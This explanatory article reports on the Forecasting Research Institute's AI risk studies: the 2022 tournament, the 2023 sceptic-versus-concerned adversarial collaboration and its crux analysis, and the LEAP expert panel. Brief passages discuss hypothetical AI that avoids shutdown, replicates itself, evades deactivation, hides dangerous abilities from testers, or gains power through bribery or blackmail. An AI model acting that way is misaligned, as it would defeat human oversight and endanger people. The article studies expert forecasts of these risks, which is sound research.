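# The Forecasting Research Institute's work on AI after its 2022 tournament: the adversarial collaboration and the expert panels

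## The 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how well people predict the future and how decision-makers can use their predictions. Its subjects include AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, according to *About FRI*. The institute launched in December 2022, and *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute* lists a core team of six, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger. Tetlock, now FRI's chief scientist, had run forecasting tournaments that identified a group he called superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. That record comes mostly from geopolitical questions due to be answered within two years, and nobody yet knows how much of this skill carries over to forecasts many decades ahead.

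From June to October 2022, FRI researchers ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They asked superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity how likely nuclear weapons, pathogens or AI were to cause a disaster by 2100, and added dozens of shorter-run questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said the researchers wanted to make both groups' estimates public because policy debates about these risks rest on probabilities that people rarely state.

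*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median forecasts for 2100 were a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction, counting all causes. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median forecasts were 9% and 1%. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every threat, but the two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of AI-caused catastrophe and a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

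Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have looked for confirmation of what they already believed rather than weighing evidence methodically, since the questions were so distant that they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

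Critics offered the simpler explanation that the two sides had never properly engaged. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird, who took part, wrote that team discussion dwindled as the tournament went on. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and admitted being unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped.

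### How the follow-up worked

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a second study, partly to test these objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), rival scientists usually do this by jointly designing a study to test their competing predictions, an approach that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed. FRI's participants could not run an experiment on their question, which concerned the year 2100, so they exchanged arguments and forecasts and looked for "cruxes", events due by 2030 that would change their estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal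 *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

The researchers recruited 22 people. Eleven were "sceptics": nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The other eleven were the "concerned" group, whom the researchers expected to forecast above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, recommended the first of them. The rest came from a wider search in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and several had strong forecasting records on short-run questions.

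The central question for all participants was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or at least a million years with either world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million.

Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and intervened a few times when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks each sceptic also had a one-to-one video call with a concerned participant. Each summarised the other's view, and the pair then tried to generate cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. The sceptics were also assigned essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history, and three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency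 and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Because of that imbalance, the study is a fairly good answer to the complaint that superforecasters had not done the reading, but a weaker test of the opposite worry, that people alarmed about AI spend too little time with thoughtful sceptics.

### Forecasts before and after

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The highest estimate among the sceptics never reached the lowest in the concerned group, though the two were close by the end, at 2% and 2.4%.

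The severe definition does not appear to have created the gap. When the researchers asked about a far lower bar, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

Even the small movement in the medians is weak evidence of persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the reaction of policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, the largest drop in the study, and pointed to a public warning by leading figures in AI. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their first forecast had left out. The project may have prompted that thinking, but the other two were reacting to the news.

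Rosenberg and colleagues print the individual forecasts in an appendix. In a group of eleven, the median is the forecast of the person ranked sixth. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% only because one participant went from 25% to 20%, explaining that relevant people had taken the risk more seriously than expected. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, also because one person revised their forecast.

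Of the other three concerned participants who changed their forecasts, one gave no reason, and one had found evidence that other human species fared less badly after *Homo sapiens* arrived than first assumed. Only the third, who went from 65% to 55%, credited the forum discussions, along with the forecasting exercises. This person had hardly come around to the skeptics' view, since they now thought it more likely that an AI would take over without wiping out humanity, an outcome they put at 10%.

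Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Their mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so whether the group moved towards the other side depends on which average is used. The study had no comparison group of similar people who made the same forecasts without the discussions, so it cannot separate the effect of the eight weeks of debate from that of the news over the same period, when GPT-4 was in the headlines.

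### Whether the two sides understood each other

To check whether the lack of movement came from the groups misunderstanding each other, the researchers ended with a survey that asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The lists matched fairly well. Concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics think extinction requires many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's arguments that progress has been fast, that nobody knows how to align AI with human intentions, and that commercial incentives discourage caution. They could also describe "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

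The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case, however, leaves out the argument that *survival* requires many things to go right. Only one concerned participant put it that way in the survey, but others pressed it repeatedly in discussion, and it is close to the centre of the dispute. The concerned group's summary omits the sceptics' point that there is little reason to expect AIs to want to harm large numbers of people. The researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and they did not ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. They did ask how satisfied participants were with the other group. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

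In one recorded call, a concerned participant under the alias Wesley spoke with Blake, a sceptic whose forecast was about one in a thousand. Blake accepted that AI might far surpass humans, thought present safeguards looked insufficient, and did not know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley could repeat each of these views but could not see how they led to such a low forecast. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for millions of possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley replied, "Why does the complexity save you?", and the call ended without resolving the question.

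Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding "moderate" in the executive summary but "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" fits better. The study makes it unlikely that ignorance of the other side's arguments is the main cause of the disagreement, but they acknowledge that being able to list an argument shows only limited understanding of it.

### Forecasts beyond the central question

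At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed both groups about a wider range of outcomes. Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

They disagree about what would follow. The concerned group's median probability that a powerful AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was about 0.02%. The survey then grouped extinction with two other severe outcomes: the loss of half the human population, or a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale (the median country at the time, Bolivia, scored 5.7). The forecasts over a thousand years were as follows.

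| At least one severe outcome from AI | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues take the last row to mean that the concerned group sees a 40% chance of a severe outcome within the millennium and the sceptics 30%. On that reading, much of the disagreement is about timing. These two figures are less certain than they look, because medians of separate questions need not add up. Summing the sceptics' figures for the three periods gives 39.6%, not 30%, which would put the groups almost level. However, the sceptics' 70% for "none" is higher than the forecasts of at least three-quarters of the concerned group, so individual forecasts overlap less than the close medians suggest. Some of the agreement also comes from asking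 about more kinds of harm over a much longer time.

The timing gap is widest on the question of when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned median was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven answered "never". (Some participants did not regard this displacement as necessarily bad.)

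In written rationales and three follow-up calls, sceptics gave several reasons why it would take some 350 years to get from powerful AI to AI in charge. A long tail of important tasks may still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robotics may lag well behind reasoning, and controlling the physical world requires physical abilities. Societies might also decline to deploy the technology widely, because of cost or by collective choice. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 20.4% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots if it could act through computer systems or by bribing and blackmailing people. They also expected human-level AI to speed up the research that produces its successors.

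The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The sceptics' median was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Even within each group, participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Of the 22, ten thought it would make a later catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no connection. One concerned participant regarded explosive growth as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be lethal, while another saw it as proof that humans had learned to control AI.

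### Differences in worldview

Much of the argument had little to do with AI itself. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics tend to list the things that must all happen for humanity to die out (someone builds a superintelligence, it turns hostile, it finds a means, nobody stops it) and multiply their probabilities, an approach Teshi called "default-success". Concerned participants tend to multiply the probabilities of the things that must all happen for humanity to survive, which Teshi called "default-failure".

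Some invented numbers show how much the two habits' estimates can differ. Suppose extinction needs four steps, each with an 18% chance given the ones before it. The chance of extinction is then about 0.1%, the sceptics' starting median. Suppose instead that survival needs four safeguards to hold, each with a 93% chance. The chance of survival is then about 75%, which leaves a 25% risk of extinction, the concerned group's starting median. None of these inputs is outlandish. Both calculations describe the same event, so a consistent forecaster should get the same answer either way. In practice the answer depends on which outcome the forecaster assigns the unimagined cases to. Each side assigns them to its own default, and Wesley and Blake were stuck on this disagreement.

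Each default draws on a different idea of good evidence. Sceptics start from base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened before. They argue that the world usually changes slowly, that new technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect, and that alarming theories have a poor record. Blake cited the "population bomb" and the feared Y2K computer failure. Sceptics also expect people to react once a danger becomes visible. The concerned group's precedent is the arrival of humans, after which large mammals vanished from most continents. This group doubts that base rates from ordinary technologies apply to something more intelligent than its makers, so it relies on theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics trust least. Both sides agree that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is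 that AI will end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or that the species will go on comfortably alongside something smarter than itself.

This account of the disagreement is plausible, but it is based on the researchers' reading of forum posts, calls and survey answers rather than on a separate measurement of worldview. They say they do not know why people take one side or the other, and mention training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons.

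### How far the findings reach

The study had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because their views were far apart. The results therefore don't describe AI researchers or forecasters in general, and people with middling estimates are missing. The selection of sceptics also made convergence less likely. All eleven had taken part in the XPT and forecast below 1% there, so anyone the tournament had persuaded to take a high risk seriously was ineligible. The concerned group came largely through the funder's network, whose staff also recommended the sceptics' reading. That was a reasonable way to find capable advocates, and it addresses the complaint that the XPT lacked them, but another network might have produced different ones.

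Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods, and participants on both sides called their own forecasts speculative.

Is so little movement unusual for an adversarial collaboration? Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects in the sciences. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed and 24% that they had not, while 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that they now saw when each side's theory held. As one participant said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." The 34% is probably flattering to the method, because every respondent came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. (Tetlock is an author of both this survey and the FRI study.)

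Most of those scholars also had an advantage over FRI's participants because they had run a joint study and could look at the results. The sceptics and the concerned group had only each other's arguments and the news. By a crude measure, half of them (six concerned participants and five sceptics) still ended closer to the other side than they began, but mostly by small amounts and often for reasons unrelated to the debate.

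## Which events before 2030 would change the two groups' minds

In the 2023 study, an event was a strong crux for a participant only if they thought it had a real chance of happening by 2030 and learning whether it happened would shift their probability of an existential catastrophe. Events that nobody expects score poorly, even if they would frighten everyone.

Participants and FRI staff proposed about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the staff picked about eleven of the most promising, quickly turned them into forecasting questions and asked for "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes each. This produced 33 questions. The staff then wrote fuller criteria for four questions, and participants spent about an hour on each. Three were more careful versions of flash questions: whether evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI models, whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing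 size, and whether the US would adopt a list of AI policies. The fourth was the question about explosive economic growth, which resolves only in 2070.

For each question, participants gave the probability that the crux event C would happen, P(C), and the probability of the catastrophe U if it did, P(U|C). The researchers calculated the probability of U if C did not happen, P(U|not C), from these two numbers and the participant's overall P(U).

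### Measuring how much an answer would matter

Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects the answer to a question to change their own estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate it as:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C) ‖ P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. When someone moves from an old probability p to a new probability q for a yes-or-no event, it is:

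D(q ‖ p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms are base 10. Forecasters often score themselves by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. D is how much a person who used to believe p and now believes q expects that score to improve because of the switch.

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would put the risk at 28% if it did. Those cases account for 9.8 points of her 20% (0.35 × 28). The other 10.2 points come from the remaining 65% of cases, so she would put the risk at 15.7% if the event didn't happen. The divergence from her original estimate is 0.00797 for the rise to 28% and 0.00267 for the fall to 15.7%. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045. A perfectly informative question, which would tell Alice whether the catastrophe happens,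 has a VOI of 0.217 for her, so this crux has 2.08% of the maximum. That is about as good as the concerned group's better cruxes.

The maximum depends heavily on a person's starting probability. It is about 0.24 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The move from 15% to 18% still has the larger raw divergence, though (0.0015 against 0.0002). The move from 0.1% to 0.2% is larger only after each divergence is divided by that person's maximum, so the percent of maximum is the better figure for comparing the two groups.

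### What would move each group

The table shows the median percent of maximum VOI for some of the questions that resolve by 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
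| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 0% | 0% |

Each group's top crux was whether people like its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change more as evidence than as a reason to defer, because people whose reasoning they trust would have changed their minds only if something had happened to justify it. That is sensible, but it leaves open which events would justify the change.

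The researchers also say that the groups' lists of top cruxes otherwise have nothing in common. This is true by raw VOI, where the evaluators' question ranks eighth for the sceptics. But it ranks second for them by percent of maximum, so the lists have more in common than they appear to.

The zeros at the bottom are surprising because people often discuss these topics as relevant to AI risk. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and risk, or thought 4% growth unremarkable by historical standards. The groups disagreed widely about whether testing would become mandatory (the concerned group's median forecast was 80% and the sceptics' was 10%), but the median member of each group would have kept the same risk estimate whether or not it did.

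Some unlikely events would change participants' forecasts a great deal. If most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem came to accept a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of harm, and two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise their median forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, though they gave that only about a 0.25% chance.

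### Which answers would bring the groups together

Two people can both learn a lot from an event and still disagree more afterward. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much learning whether the event happened is expected to reduce their disagreement. The researchers measure disagreement by adding the divergence of the first person's probability from the second's to the divergence of the second's from the first's. VOD is the current disagreement minus the average disagreement after the two people learn the answer. A crux is "convergent" if its VOD is positive and "divergent" if it is negative. Since the two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, the researchers weight the average using the geometric mean of their odds.

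The strongest convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, or a similar project will find the three abilities in leading models. The pair with the median result was Blake, the sceptic from the recorded call, and Yael, a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
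| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a "yes" is 22.17%. On the logarithmic measure, the two groups' disagreement is 0.4928 now and would be 0.6961 after a "yes" or 0.4010 after a "no". The weighted average of the last two is 0.4665, a fall of about 5.3%, which matches the published 5.35% apart from rounding. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. They seem to have taken 5.35% off 22.7, which applies a percentage from the logarithmic measure to a gap in percentage points. The weighted average of the gaps in the table is about 21.7 points, a fall of one point rather than 1.2.

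Even this small convergence depends on the compromise probability. Consistent forecasters cannot expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction, and at Yael's own 31.5% the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely, which lowers the compromise probability and gives more weight to a "no", the answer that would reassure Yael. Pairs who disagree more about the event can therefore converge more. Riley, from the concerned group, gave a "yes" a 55% chance, while the sceptic Flint gave it 1%, and the answer would remove about 23% of their disagreement.

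The evaluators' question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting its flash and one-hour versions together. The next best question, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without being asked, was best for seven pairs. Most of the convergence would come from a "no", which would lower the median concerned estimate from 25% to 22.8%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1% (an appendix gives 0.25%), but the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. If the concerned group is right about how likely a "yes" is, the sceptics would learn over a hundred times more from this question than they expect.

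Participants disagreed on what a "yes" would mean. Kim, a sceptic, would rise from 0.02% to 5% because a self-copying AI that nobody could track down would make later disasters far more plausible. Ume, who was concerned, would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system with these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them to its testers, so an open demonstration would probably mean the system was aligned.

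The strongest divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median pair was Riley, at 30%, and Claire, a sceptic at one in a billion. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% after a "yes" and rise to 33.8% after a "no", while Claire's would not change. Their compromise probability makes a "no" much more likely, so their disagreement would grow by 10.33% on average. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said the researchers' change of mind would make no difference to them.

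No single event before 2030 therefore accounts for much of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues put the share at roughly 5% to 10%.

### How far to trust the answers

Some of these low figures follow from arithmetic. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%. During the study, one sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

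The answers also changed when people thought for longer. In their flash forecasts, the concerned group's median risk estimate if two escalating AI disasters occurred was 37%, well above their starting point. After an hour's thought it was 17%, below their starting point, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' policy forecasts were also inconsistent. Their median probability that the US would implement at least four of twelve proposed AI policies was 15%, but it was 50% in the longer version, which required at least five. The longer version may have allowed an extra year, but that hardly explains why they gave the stricter condition about three times the probability.

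People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but three of them cited policy or the public reaction to GPT-4 when they lowered their forecasts during the study. Participants' starting estimates also shifted from crux to crux, according to *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code.

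Each group had only eleven people, so much of the ranking is noise. The researchers resampled the participants at random many times to see which results were stable. The concerned group's top cruxes did well in nearly every resample. The sceptics' top crux ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of them, but most of their other rankings were close to chance. The researchers also didn't ask what participants would think if several cruxes happened together. If evaluators find dangerous abilities, AI is probably also writing better AI by then, and the two together could have a far larger effect than either alone.

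The criteria were also worded loosely enough that two people could give different conditional forecasts because they were imagining different events. One reader of the report asked whether "avoiding deactivation" meant renting computers from several cloud companies, so that new copies start when one is shut down, or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. Blake worried that testers could push a model into behaviour that it would never show unprompted. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, argues that people who disagree often see the world differently to begin with, so FRI's method of asking everyone about the same events may miss what matters to some of them.

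A conditional forecast doesn't imply that the condition causes the outcome. A participant who would worry more if the US regulated AI doesn't necessarily think regulation is harmful, because the government might act only after something alarming had happened. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because the condition either happens or doesn't, and the forecast for the other case can't be checked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how FRI is trying to get round this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing. FRI is using the game to test AI forecasters, which did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a comparison FRI made about a year earlier.

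### Conditional Trees

The participants may have missed better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate FRI project that was already looking for them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then named events at successive dates, typically three, that would be increasingly strong signs of danger, and said how far each would move their estimate. Their answers formed a "conditional tree", a simple diagram of events and their effect on the final probability. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

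The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much each would change their minds. For comparison, the superforecasters also judged the AI questions with the most users on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025), and nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. The most informative interview question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. It reached 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

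This is decent evidence that careful interviews find cruxes better than choosing popular questions does, but popularity is a weak comparison, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions for many reasons and few are trying to predict extinction. The eight judges were also mostly sceptical about AI risk, so the ninefold advantage may not hold for people who are more worried. McCaslin and colleagues found weak signs of the same split as in the adversarial collaboration, with superforecasters more interested in concrete harms and experts in advanced capabilities and alignment. The method also takes a lot of work. Some of its questions are now open to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus.

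### Five cruxes in late 2026

Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, and none of the five below has a formal answer yet. The percentages are the median probabilities of a "yes" that each group gave in 2023.

| Crux | What counts as a "yes" | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting skill | In 2030, an AI is more accurate on 100 set questions than the median forecast of a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
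| Novel mathematics | By 2030, an AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% |
| AI coding | Before 2030, an AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% |
| Mandatory testing | By 2030, the US government implements a regulation that makes testing compulsory before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% |
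| Evaluators' finding | By the end of 2030, METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can devise effective plans to replicate themselves, acquire resources effectively and evade deactivation "in the wild" | 25% | 1% |

The crux on AI forecasting skill looks close to a "yes". According to Alexander, AI forecasters had equalled or beaten the best humans on ordinary questions by November 2026. But the crux depends on a particular contest that nobody has yet held, in which half the questions are on subjects with long data series, such as the price of oil, and half are on subjects without them, such as a small-town mayoral election.

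The event in mathematics has effectively happened, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Alexander counts this among the advances that leading forecasters underestimated. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers is supposed to decide whether the key pieces of a solution came from an AI. In 2023 both groups thought the event unlikely, and neither expected it to change their risk estimates much. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it did not, and the sceptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%.

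The coding question is harder to judge. AI now writes long programs, but few human programmers meet the standard set by "reliably" and "without bugs". Congress has passed no general requirement to test AI systems. The criterion doesn't specify which systems a rule must cover or how thorough the tests must be, so a narrow rule might count as a "yes". Evaluators now test leading models for abilities like those in the fifth question, but nobody has formally ruled on whether any model meets all three conditions.

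## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the survey on AI and the economy

In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a much larger project than the 2023 study. Its purpose is to find out what AI experts in general expect and how their expectations change, which the earlier study could not show. FRI sends the same people five or six new questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Each round is called a "wave" and usually has one theme. From the second year, FRI will repeat some earlier questions.

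### Who is on the panel and how it works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of surveys. The panel had 339 experts who completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Most of the members of the public had put a lot of effort into earlier FRI studies.

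FRI wanted the kind of experts policymakers would consult, so it listed often-cited computer scientists and economists, staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks, and let invitees recommend others. Of the roughly 4,000 people listed, 280 took part, along with another 59 experts, most of whom seem to have been recommended. About 28% of those who accepted had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the original list, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. FRI weights the answers to correct for these differences, which barely changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, for instance if the lab employees who replied think differently from those who ignored the invitation.

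Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. There are also prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

Some questions ask for the probability of an event and some for a single best estimate. Many ask for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of some quantity. A panellist's 25th percentile is the value that they think has a one-in-four chance of turning out too high. If that value is ten points above the outcome, the scoring rule gives a penalty of 7.5 (0.75 × 10), and if it is ten points below, the penalty is 2.5 (0.25 × 10). Panellists therefore do best, on average, by stating the value they believe.

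The headline results are medians of the experts' middle estimates, which hide two kinds of spread. Experts disagree with each other, and each expert is also unsure. To measure both, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three figures and average the curves into one "pooled" distribution. Its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts

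Across the questions that allowed this calculation, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

FRI prefers to resolve questions with outside data, such as benchmark results or company reports. Where no such data exist, panellists will estimate the true value on the resolution date. For some later questions, FRI may use "intersubjective" scoring, which scores people by how their answers compare with other people's. This lets FRI score questions that have no objective answer, but if panellists share a mistaken belief, it could reward them for repeating it.

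### What the experts expected

The first three waves had 18 questions. Two allowed only written answers, and FRI dropped another, on AI in schools, because panellists had read it in opposite ways. The table shows some of the experts' forecasts.

| Forecast | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 10% to 40% |
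| Change in US white-collar jobs, 2025 to 2030 | +2% | −4% to +5% |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| The same by 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% |

The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%. A quarter of the experts forecast 5% or less for 2030, though even 5% would be a large rise. The median expert expected the share of American adults who use AI for companionship every day to rise from 6% to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040.

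Panellists forecast AI's overall impact by 2040 using a scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* that ranks technologies the way earthquakes are ranked. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and a 32% chance that it would match a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press. They gave a 16% chance that it would matter no more than the video recorder. FRI will never resolve this question because it considers the answer inherently subjective.

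The panellists' forecast of 18% for work hours was about nine times the starting level of 2% that FRI had shown them, which came from an early version of a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues used its midpoint, 4.1%, as the baseline for their report, which is why the forecast is often quoted as a fourfold increase. Only the 2% figure could have influenced the forecasts, and panellists who had seen 4.1% might well have gone higher than 18%.

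Wave 4, in November and December 2025, was about whether AI would speed up AI research. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. At the 15 top technology companies, people with at most a year's experience made up 7% of new hires, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert expected that share to recover only to 7.8% in 2040. The median expert also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, and leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by then, up from $14.2 million.

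### Experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts from the first three waves, choosing forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster or slower AI progress. Superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert predicted faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster only about 55% of the time.

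Superforecasters and experts disagreed widely on a few questions. The median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the experts. But superforecasters expected 45% of new-drug sales in 2040 to come from AI discoveries, while experts expected 25%.

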